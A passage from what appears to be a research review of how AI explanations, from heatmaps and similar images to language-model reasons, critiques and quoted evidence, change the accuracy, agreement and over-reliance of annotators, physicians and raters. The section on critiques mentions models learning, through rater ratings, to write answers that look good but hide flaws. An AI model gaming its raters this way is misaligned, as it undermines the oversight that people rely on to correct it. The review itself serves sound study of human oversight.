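Other explanations that point to part of an image have had mixed effects. In *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, Prinster and Mahmood (2024) tested 220 physicians on chest X-rays, comparing local explanations, which justify the advice on a particular image, with global ones, which describe how the AI works in general. When the advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was low with both types, at 23.6% for local and 26.1% for global.

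*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a small gain from explanations that combined text and pictures. The 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy when they saw the system's explanations along with its predictions, compared with 79.9% when they saw only the predictions. Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse. The study did not test text or pictures alone, so the gain may not depend on having both.

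### From judging one finding to making a free diagnosis

Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study only had to accept or reject one suggestion, which was always that a finding was present. All the model's errors were therefore false alarms, so the results can't show whether explanations help people notice a disease the model has missed. An explanation of one finding might even draw attention away from others. Participants also never had to replace a wrong finding with the right one, whereas annotators must do so when there are many possible labels.

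In Nahulanthran and colleagues' study, participants guessed the model's answer and also chose their own label for each face from seven emotions. They saw the explanation but not the model's prediction. The text helped people anticipate the model's answers, but no format significantly changed the accuracy of their own labels.

Xu and colleagues also had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions by typing in up to three possible diagnoses. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points on average. Written explanations produced the smallest gain of any format, though it did not differ significantly from the gain with the prediction and confidence figure alone. Wrong advice barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers attribute to their expertise. But only 11.5% of their unaided first choices were right, so their accuracy could not have fallen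 much.

The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than with no advice. Among the public, written explanations weakened this match when the AI was wrong. The same format may therefore help experts judge when to doubt themselves but give laypeople false confidence.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared written formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the study, 101 radiologists typed a diagnosis for each of 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other groups received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

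| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnosis followed, when the explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. The researchers argue that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, and radiologists did over-rely on GPT-4 far less with it than with the ranked list. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the single diagnosis seems to come from radiologists accepting more correct diagnoses and from GPT-4 making fewer mistakes when it wrote out its reasoning. Among cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct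 in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

The ranked list may have misled radiologists by seeming complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people who see five named options are less likely to think of a sixth. A test like Kayser and colleagues', in which people judge a single suggested finding rather than a list, would not detect this effect.

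## Image labelling and the choice to answer "I don't know"

Kayser and colleagues' participants could express doubt only about findings they thought were present. An "I don't know" button lets annotators decline to label any item. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, counted how often people used such a button while labelling facial expressions. Some heatmaps led to far fewer "I don't know" answers than others, but people also repeated more of the model's mistakes when shown those heatmaps. Later image experiments found that annotators can feel sure, or agree with one another, and still be wrong. None of these researchers trained a model on the participants' labels.

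### Faces seen through a heatmap

Sixty-two annotators on Mechanical Turk judged whether partly masked faces looked angry or happy. The mask revealed only the pixels that a heatmap method had scored as having the most influence on EmoPy, an open-source emotion classifier. Each face appeared ten times in a row, starting with 5% of its pixels and ending with 60%. Each time, the annotator clicked "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know". Annotators never saw the model's answer, so a heatmap could influence them only through the pixels it revealed.

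Annotators chose "I don't know" 1,197 times out of 1,860 (64%) when 6% of the pixels were visible, and never when 60% were. Between those levels, abstentions depended on which of three heatmap methods had chosen the pixels. They were most common with the plain gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if a pixel changed slightly, and least common with guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals. When 6–15% of the pixels were visible, annotators gave almost twice as many labels with guided backpropagation as with the gradient. Accuracy was also highest with guided backpropagation and lowest with the gradient, with layer-wise relevance propagation in between. The accuracy gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible and disappeared once more than 45% were.

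Reaction times also peaked around 15%. Biessmann and Refiano attribute this to cognitive load. With fewer pixels, people quickly realised they couldn't tell, and with more, they had usually decided already and kept clicking the same label. But because the pixels always appeared in the same order, the later drop in reaction time shows little about how hard those images were. Someone who saw a face for the first time with a third of its pixels visible might have needed longer.

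Accuracy was as low as 20% when few pixels were visible, although guessing between two emotions would give 50%, so the researchers probably counted every "I don't know" as a wrong answer. If so, a heatmap that only made people more willing to guess would raise their accuracy, since about half the guesses would be right. Guided backpropagation may have revealed more useful pixels, made people more willing to answer, or both.

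When the model had misclassified a face, annotators gave the same wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation, at least while 6–19% of the pixels were visible. The researchers describe this as a bias towards the algorithm, but annotators never saw the model's answer, so they could not have been deferring to it. The pixels that led the model to the wrong answer may have misled them too. Fewer "I don't know" answers could also produce this result, because there were only two emotions, so any wrong answer about a misclassified face matched the model's. EmoPy was right only about 60% of the time, even when people could read every face.

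### When abstentions become labels

In an invented example, an annotator sorts 100 photographs into "angry" and "happy". She labels 70 of them, gets 63 right (90%), and skips 30. A new heatmap then makes her more willing to answer, so she skips only 10. Her original 70 labels stay the same. The table shows how the accuracy of the 20 new labels affects the data set. In the last column, a specialist who is right 95% of the time labels the photographs she skips.

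| Accuracy of the 20 new labels | Her right labels | Her wrong labels | Data set accuracy without the skipped photographs | Data set accuracy with the specialist's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 63 | 7 | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 82 | 8 | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| 75% | 78 | 12 | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 73 | 17 | 81.1% | 82.5% |

The labels already in the data set are 90% accurate, so if nobody else labels the skipped photographs, adding new labels for them raises the data set's accuracy only if those labels are more than 90% accurate. That is difficult to achieve, because the labeller skipped these photographs for being hard. If a specialist is available, the new labels must be more than 95% accurate to improve the data set, though they save the specialist from labelling 20 photographs.

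A larger data set can be more useful even if it is less accurate. An annotator with 75% accuracy adds 15 right labels and 5 wrong ones, and a model might learn more from the larger set if the errors are random. If accuracy is only 50%, the new labels are random guesses and the model learns nothing from them. The new labels do more harm if they repeat the model's own mistakes.

Counting only her correct labels would hide all this, because that count rises from 63 to 73 even when the new labels are no better than coin tosses. A study that treats abstentions as errors would therefore report a ten-point improvement.

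### Feeling sure about hard items

People often don't notice that an item is hard. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 659 people to identify one handwritten digit each, and another 665 to judge whether one online review was good, average or bad. Everyone saw a neural network's answer, which was wrong for half of the items, and most people also saw an explanation. The researchers had already tested the items on other people to find out which were hard, and counted a digit as hard if at most 40% of those people had identified it correctly.

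Participants said whether they were "very confident" or "not very confident" in their decision. Only 34.5% of those with a hard digit and 14.0% of those with a hard review chose "not very confident". Of the 215 people who said they were very confident about a hard digit, 92 were wrong. For hard reviews, 211 of 284 were wrong. The researchers had chosen these items because people tended to get them wrong, which partly explains the error rates but not the confidence. An "I don't know" button would probably have prevented few of these errors, since people press it only when they know they are unsure.

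Cau and colleagues expected people to depend more on the explanation when an item was hard. They asked participants to rank the item, the model's answer and the explanation by how much each had helped. Participants ranked the item first whether it was easy or hard. For digits, they ranked the explanation second when the model was wrong and third when it was right. For reviews, they ranked it second in both cases. These rankings record what participants thought had helped them, which may differ from what changed their answers.

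The explanations did not make the model's uncertainty obvious either, as people recognised only about 22% of the cases in which the model was uncertain. For digits, people took around 210 seconds with an explanation and 103 without one, partly because with an explanation they also had to answer a question about the model's confidence.

### Agreement among people labelling bees

In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann measured uncertainty by how much people's answers to the same image differed. They recruited 1,200 people on the crowdwork site Toloka to distinguish three similar species of wild bee. Each person labelled ten photographs alone, ten with help from a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and then ten more alone.

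The researchers divided people into six groups of 200 and gave the groups different kinds of help. All six saw the predicted species, and all but one saw the model's confidence. Two groups also saw small pictures of visual features, marked green if relevant to the prediction and red if not. Another two saw three similar training photographs that the model had classified the same way.

Every group was more accurate with help than without it. Showing explanations with the prediction did not make people significantly more accurate than showing the prediction alone. People did no better on the last ten photographs than on the first ten, so they showed no sign of learning from the help. Across all groups, the uncertainty score fell from 0.036 without help to 0.015 with it, and the share of answers that matched the model's rose from 57% to 72%.

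The score measures only whether people gave the same answer, though Chiaburu and colleagues interpret the lower score as greater confidence. If everyone copied the same wrong species, the score would be almost zero. The score is also insensitive to moderate disagreement. It is the entropy of the answers after a conversion called softmax. The averages are so low that the researchers seem to have applied softmax to raw vote counts, which greatly exaggerates the lead of the most common answer. If so, when 100 people split 55 to 45 on an image, the score would be about 0.0005, as though almost all of them agreed.

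The most useful results come from the photographs that the model got wrong:

| Help in addition to the prediction | Answers that matched the model's error |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Confidence | 52.3% |
| Confidence and visual features (CoProNN method) | 47.7% |
| Confidence and visual features (TCAV method) | 45.3% |
| Confidence and similar photographs (gradient similarity) | 63.0% |
| Confidence and similar photographs (representer points) | 69.1% |

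People who saw similar photographs repeated the model's errors 11 to 17 points more often than people who saw only the prediction and confidence. Those who saw visual features repeated the errors slightly less often. The researchers report no significance tests for these differences, and the pool contained only 45 photographs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But the increase appeared with both methods of choosing similar photographs and with neither method of showing features.

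### Similar images can support a label or test it

Three photographs of the predicted species are persuasive even if the bee belongs to another species. The system chose the photographs that most resembled the bee from those the model had classified as the predicted species. People therefore saw no examples of the alternatives.

Cau and colleagues found a similar effect with digits. When the model was confident but wrong, people who saw three similar digits were less accurate than people who saw a heatmap or no explanation. For reviews, similar examples increased agreement with the model only when it was uncertain. These results depend on very few items, because each type of explanation came with its own digits and reviews. Only two digits tested the effect of similar examples when the model was confident but wrong, so one very misleading digit could account for much of the difference.

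Whether similar images help may depend on how well people know the subject. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject labels from a ResNet-34 image classifier. Some judged images from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand categories, many of them everyday objects. Others judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the model's confidence, and some also saw one type of heatmap or three similar images with the predicted label.

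| Help in addition to the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap (Grad-CAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap (extremal perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Highlight on the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better when shown similar images than when shown Grad-CAM or the object highlight. On dog breeds, people shown similar images or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people shown no explanation. This reversal makes sense if people need to know what distinguishes one category from another. Most people can see that a cup doesn't match three photographs of bowls, but many couldn't see that a dog doesn't match three photographs of a closely related breed.

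The object highlight came from a separate program that used no information from the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. Pointing at the object may therefore have mattered more than showing how the model made its decision. Standard automatic scores for heatmaps, such as whether the hottest point falls on the object, also poorly predicted how well people did with the heatmaps. Biessmann and Refiano similarly found that testing the model on the masked faces did not show which heatmap would help people most.

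The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the images in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, including a third that the researchers had altered to fool it. The researchers also estimated people's accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the classifier is usually right. On ImageNet, people reached an estimated 84.8% with the classifier's confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with heatmaps. A program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level reached 80.8%. On dog breeds, the same kind of program reached 81.1%, and people did worse with or without heatmaps.

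A system can also search for similar images in every category, so the results sometimes contradict its own label. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this with 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds. Each person identified 12 birds, first alone and then with a model's advice, which was right half the time. Some saw the three most similar photographs from the training data, whatever species they showed. Others saw a computer-generated description of the bird's colouring, such as a yellow belly or a striped breast.

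The researchers called a set of photographs incorrect if at least two of the three showed a species other than the predicted one. As with the chest X-rays, right advice could come with an incorrect explanation and wrong advice with a correct one. Experts who had identified a bird correctly and then received wrong advice kept their own answer only 29% of the time when all three photographs showed the predicted species. They kept it 57% of the time when most of the photographs showed other species.

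Contradictory photographs made people doubt good advice as well as bad. Non-experts whose first answer was wrong switched to the model's correct answer 26 percentage points less often when most of the photographs showed other species. Among experts, the drop was 16 points, though this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

Errors in the written descriptions changed these rates by less than ten points. Morrison and colleagues conclude that photographs deceive people more easily than text does, although they say they did not set out to compare the two formats directly. The errors differed in severity. A description counted as incorrect if it got one detail wrong, such as the colour of the head, while an incorrect set of photographs showed at least two wrong birds.

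### Expertise, assertive wording and cognitive style

Morrison and colleagues used a short identification test to divide people into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. The model alone would have scored 50%.

| Group and explanation | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, written description | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, similar photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |
| Experts, written description | 48.2% | 56.9% |
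| Experts, similar photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |

Non-experts gained far more from the model than experts did, but mostly by copying it, and they would have scored slightly higher if they had copied it every time. Experts using the model did better than either the experts or the model alone. Incorrect explanations reduced non-experts' accuracy to 42.9% with descriptions and 36.7% with photographs, compared with about 49% for correct explanations in either format. In Ghai and colleagues' much smaller experiment, less knowledgeable annotators also seemed more vulnerable to a misleading explanation.

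The researchers also varied how assertive the explanations sounded. Some contained "definitely" and "clearly", some "might be" and "appears to be", and the rest were neutral. The wording had no significant effect on how often people switched to right advice or resisted wrong advice. Each person saw only four explanations in each style, so the study could have missed a small effect. The wording was also unrelated to the model's confidence or accuracy, so people had no reason to pay attention to it. An earlier mammogram study by Calisto and colleagues, which Morrison and colleagues cite, found that assertiveness did affect people's trust.

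When asked which wording they preferred and when, 31 of the 136 participants wanted it to reflect how confident the model was. Others liked assertive wording because it would make them feel "more secure", and one wanted it for topics they knew nothing about. Assertive wording is risky in that case, because people who know nothing about a topic are the least able to tell when a confident explanation is wrong.

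*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) further analysed the same 136 people by cognitive style, using a questionnaire that measured how strongly they preferred to think in words or in pictures. People with a more verbal style tended to do better with written descriptions, and those with a less verbal style did better with photographs (*p* = 0.04).

Matching the format to the person also had a drawback. Among people who saw descriptions, those with a verbal style were right 63.5% of the time when the description was correct and 51.0% when it was wrong. For people with a visual style, the figures were 50.0% and 44.1%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that verbal people depended more on the text and so were more often misled by its mistakes.

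This evidence is too weak to justify using a questionnaire to assign annotators to formats. The percentages imply that only about 16 people with a verbal style saw descriptions. The results also seem to contain an error, because they give accuracies of 60.7% for the verbal experts and 50% for the verbal non-experts when descriptions were correct, and those two groups cannot average 63.5%.

### Features that people can correct

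The visual features in the bee experiment did not increase copying, and more recent research has let people edit such features. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) used a model that first detects features people can name and then predicts the label from those features alone. If the model misses the stripes on a bird's chest, a person can switch on "striped chest" and see whether the label changes.

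In one experiment, 342 people tried to distinguish two species of sparrow in ten photographs. The model was right on eight of them. It displayed six features as boxes, coloured blue if it had detected the feature and grey if not.

| Help | Accuracy | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | |
| Label | 79% | Not significant |
| Label and features | 82% | *p* = 0.016 |
| Label and editable features | 83% | *p* = 0.005 |

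Neither group that saw features did significantly better than the group that saw only the label. People also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 (a guess) to 6 (extremely confident). The median was 4 with editable features and 3 without help, the only significant difference in confidence between groups. The group with editable features was also ten points more accurate than the group without help, but the averages don't show whether people were more confident about the answers they got right.

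About a third of the people who could edit the features never did. The rest were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the label (*p* = 0.049). Those who edited may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because leaving out people who never edited made no difference in their other experiment.

In that experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using features such as "time pressure". Overall accuracy was about the same with the label alone (81%) as with either version of the features (83%). But when the model was wrong, people who saw features they could not edit were right 68% of the time, versus 55% for those who saw only the label (*p* = 0.047). Confidence did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

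## Written reasons from language models for people who label or grade text

Bogani and colleagues' model could describe an email only with features from a fixed list, but a language model can write a new reason for every item. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) gave such reasons to people labelling social media posts. The annotators agreed more with one another and with the model, though the study cannot show whether their labels became more accurate. Later experiments had reference answers, and in most of them written reasons helped people when the model was right but misled them or gave no clear benefit when it was wrong. Passages and quotations that people could check did less harm.

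### Labelling sponsored posts with ChatGPT's reasons

Influencers often have a legal duty to disclose paid promotion. Regulators want software that finds undisclosed adverts, and people must label examples to train and test it. Bertaglia and colleagues asked 11 volunteers to judge from the captions whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Three volunteers had never labelled data, four had some experience, and four were legal experts in social media advertising. Seven people worked without help and eight saw reasons written by GPT-3.5, the standard ChatGPT model at the time, with four people doing both.

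Each reason consisted of a sentence or two of explanation and a few key words from the caption, such as a brand's account name. The researchers withheld ChatGPT's label, but it was often easy to guess from the reason. For example, one explanation mentioned a discount code, "indicating a partnership".

| Measure | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on which everyone agreed | 46.5% | 54.5% |
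| Labels that were "sponsored" | 54.6% | 59.8% |
| Majority label matched ChatGPT's | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy on posts with an open disclosure | 90.6% | 93.8% |

Unanimous agreement rose by eight percentage points, a relative increase of 17.20%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, rose by 15.65%. Alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If two people disagree on 20% of posts when chance would produce 50%, alpha is 0.6.

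The separate results for non-experts and legal experts are hard to interpret. Unanimous agreement among non-experts fell from 62.5% to 59.5%, but the group given reasons had six members instead of five, and larger groups are less often unanimous. Among legal experts, unanimous agreement rose from 76.5% to 83%, but the two figures come from different pairs of people.

The clearest sign of ChatGPT's influence comes from the four people who labelled the posts both with and without reasons. Their majority label matched ChatGPT's on 78.5% of posts without reasons and 87% with them, while the share of posts they labelled sponsored barely changed. They seem to have moved towards ChatGPT's answer on particular posts rather than just choosing "sponsored" more often.

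### How agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each label ten posts. Working alone, Anna gets posts 1–3 wrong, Ben gets 4–6 wrong and Carla gets 7–9 wrong. A model that is wrong on posts 1–3 then gives them its reasons, and all three follow it every time.

| | Working alone | Following the model |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Posts on which all three agree | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
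| Majority labels that are right | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

If annotators who make independent mistakes all follow every suggestion from a model no more accurate than they are, they agree perfectly but don't become more accurate. Their majority vote gets worse because they no longer correct one another's mistakes. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because real annotators' mistakes overlap and they don't follow every suggestion.

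Bertaglia and colleagues warn that their annotators could be consistently making the wrong judgement. They also report better accuracy, but they could measure it only on posts with a disclosure such as "#ad". The two accuracy percentages match 29 and 30 correctly labelled posts out of 32, so the improvement may be a single post.

Agreeing with ChatGPT more often would not reliably have made annotators more accurate in this task. The researchers had told it to favour "sponsored" when unsure. Its published scores on a separate set of 1,283 posts imply that it flagged about 90% of the sponsored posts, but also about 48% of the others. However, law students in an earlier project had labelled about 65% of the 200 posts as likely sponsored, under a somewhat different definition. The rise from 55% to 60% could therefore mean that annotators found more real adverts, wrongly labelled more posts as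 sponsored, or both.

Such a shift can change the conclusions people draw from the data. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, some annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels without reasons. They applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 19 of 200 quotations about vaccination, while unaided annotators applied it to 4. An analyst using the aided annotators' labels would call this motive one of the most common rather than rare. Checking with a second model offers little protection, because GPT-4's labels matched Llama 3.1's better than either model's matched people's.

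For subjective labels, some disagreement may be worth keeping. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on annotation and describe a shift from people producing labels to people checking a machine's. They argue that disagreement often reflects real differences in how people understand an item, and that having people check machine labels removes that disagreement.

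Annotators' impressions of explanations don't show whether their labels are accurate. Seven of the eight people who saw ChatGPT's reasons said they felt more confident. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators who received a model's labels and explanations called them extremely helpful and reported over 60% less exhaustion. He et al. expected explanations to add work for most short texts, because annotators would have to check the explanation as well as read the text. Both could be right if annotators save effort by not checking the explanations.

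### A written argument or the source material

Checking claims against known facts makes accuracy easier to measure. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 human-written claims each, half of them true and all meant to be hard to verify. One group of 16 worked without help, another read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and another read a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT had based on the same passages. ChatGPT's verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% when it had no passages.

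People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, there was a large difference in accuracy between people who had the passages and people who had the explanation.

| What people read | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
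|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on these claims as on claims with correct explanations.

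At these rates, people are more accurate overall with the explanation than with the passages when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If the model were right on 95% of claims, people would make about 84 correct decisions per hundred with the explanation and 78 with the passages. But with the explanation they would let through more of the model's errors, 3.3 per hundred claims instead of 2.3. Both groups would be less accurate than someone who accepted every verdict. This was also true in the experiment, where ChatGPT's accuracy was 78% and people using its explanations reached 74%.

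People given both the passages and the explanation took slightly longer than people given only the passages, so they evidently read the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, those given both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those given only the passages. With 16 people per group, this gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that having the passages cancelled the effect of a wrong explanation.

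People who read the passages were more confident than people who read only explanations, whether they were right or wrong. Reading the evidence may therefore make people surer of a label without helping them judge when to doubt it.

### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to argue that each claim was true and, separately, that it was false. Another group read the two arguments side by side. When ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, this group judged the claims correctly 56% of the time, 21 points more than people who had read that explanation. When the ordinary explanation was right, the group was 14 points less accurate than its readers. Both differences were significant. At these rates, showing both arguments improves overall accuracy only when the model is right less than about 60% of the time.

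The method works only if the argument for the wrong side is weaker, and often it wasn't. For example, ChatGPT argued both for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. It repeated that he ranked third when arguing for the claim, and said he ranked fifth when arguing against it. A reader with no other source had to guess which number ChatGPT had made up.

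People judged by which side seemed stronger in about 42% of cases. In another 27%, both arguments supported the same answer, because ChatGPT could not argue for the other one or did not follow the instruction to try. This accident helped people by showing them which answer the model could not argue for. They would lose that clue with a model that was better at arguing for false claims.

### Crowdworkers and journalists

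How much a written reason helps may depend on how well the reader knows the subject. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to rate the truthfulness of eight news items before and after seeing an AI's rating. The AI was simulated, and its rating was wrong on two items. Some participants saw only the rating. Others also saw either highlighted passages and a readability score or a written explanation.

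With the AI's help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while journalists' accuracy did not change significantly (88% to 89%). Journalists were also less likely than crowdworkers to follow the two wrong ratings. The researchers conclude that written explanations helped the crowdworkers and made no difference to the journalists.

The evidence for the claim about explanations is weaker than the evidence that the AI helped. It comes from comparing journalists with crowdworkers in each version. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers when both groups saw highlights (*p* = 0.02), but not when both saw written explanations (*p* = 0.32). The difference also wasn't significant when both saw only the rating (*p* = 0.06), and each version had only eight to ten journalists. A direct comparison of crowdworkers with and without explanations would be more convincing.

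The written explanations were also better than a model's would have been, because people wrote them, drawing on fact-checking sites such as Snopes, to represent what a future system might produce. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) appears to report on the same participants. Median accuracy was highest with written explanations, but scores varied more from person to person. The later paper concludes that explanations do not consistently improve performance and can make people overconfident.

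### Critiques for people who grade a model's answers

Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters overlook an error, training rewards the model for it, and the model may learn to write answers that look good but have hidden flaws. A written critique is meant to prevent this by pointing out what is wrong with an answer, on the assumption that people can check a suspected flaw more easily than they can find one.

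In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had raters look for flaws in summaries of long passages. Some raters saw up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt with a click. Raters found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them, and took little extra time.

Raters who report more flaws are not necessarily doing better, because they might be accepting false complaints. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw, and then judge whether the flaws raters reported were real.

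| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid flaws reported per summary (calculated) | about 0.23 | about 0.36–0.39 |

The share of false alarms hardly changed, so the critiques did not make raters noticeably worse at telling real flaws from false ones. But raters reported more flaws overall, so the number of false alarms rose along with the number of real flaws found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the reports are used. Someone revising a summary can ignore a mistaken complaint, but if the complaint lowers a rating used for training, the model learns to avoid something that was fine.

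When raters saw critiques, the share of the model's own summaries they found fault with rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower ratings may be more accurate, but the experiment had no reference scores to check them against. The critique model always produced complaints, even about a perfect summary, so raters read only criticism of the summaries. They edited just 15% of the critiques they adopted.

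OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), it caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than paid contractors did, and contractors preferred its critiques to those written by people. Contractors working without help took a median of 50 minutes per task and sometimes lacked the knowledge it required. CriticGPT still flagged bugs that did not exist. A more recent Google DeepMind study cites the paper for the trade-off between finding more real problems and inventing more false ones, and notes that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

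### Evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of what to show raters. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker had split each sentence into claims, searched the web, chosen quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict. The researchers could therefore show or hide each part separately.

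The checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided raters. A company would send these sentences to people, so the comparison of formats concentrated on them. Each of ten conditions had about 72 raters.

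| What raters saw | Accuracy where the checker was right | Accuracy where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (not a significant change) |
| Quotations, reasons and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
| Quotations, reasons, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
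| Two full cases, for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No significant change | No significant change |

Reasons with a verdict improved raters' accuracy most when the checker was right and reduced it most when the checker was wrong, so they did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Raters relied on them too much despite several warnings that the information could be misleading. Quotations were the only format that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

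When the checker was wrong, seeing only its verdict did not significantly lower raters' accuracy. Neither did seeing only its reasons, which is roughly what Bertaglia and colleagues' annotators were shown. Over-reliance was significant when raters saw the verdict together with reasons or a confidence figure. Fluent reasons may therefore make raters more likely to accept a verdict than they would be if they saw the verdict alone, though the paper does not report a direct test of that difference.

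Showing raters an argument for each side prevented over-reliance, as Si and colleagues had also found, but it didn't help when the checker was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both arguments.

The advantage of quotations is uncertain. The researchers compared each of nine formats with unaided rating, and the result for quotations (*p* = 0.023) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. The two accuracy figures for unaided raters average to about 67%, not the reported 69.3%, so one of the three figures may be wrong. A wrong verdict can also come with good quotations, which would explain why quotations did no harm when the verdict was wrong.

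In a follow-up, the checker decided the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of raters who saw quotations decided the rest. Accuracy on the full set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided and 87.7% with the checker alone. Practice may account for part of the gain, because the raters had some earlier practice when they used the quotations, while the unaided ratings came from the first round of the study.

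A final round supports that suspicion. In it, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output with reasons, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than working alone (*p* = 0.004). An explanation that helps new annotators may have to be withdrawn as they improve. An experiment with a single short session would not show this.

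### Reasons for two possible answers

A model can also present its two most likely answers with a reason for each, without claiming that either is certain. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception by an AI. Participants saw the two answers only when the model had low confidence.

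On these questions, people were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% with the two answers, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's main answer was right (*p* = 0.006) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (*p* = 0.21). The researchers call this over-reliance, but people did no worse with the two answers than alone, even when the model was wrong. Their gain may have been smaller there because those questions were harder.

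The second answer should have helped in those cases, but people tended to anchor on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. Randomising the order might reduce this, but it would also hide which answer the model ranked as more likely.

### Facts, attention and persuasion

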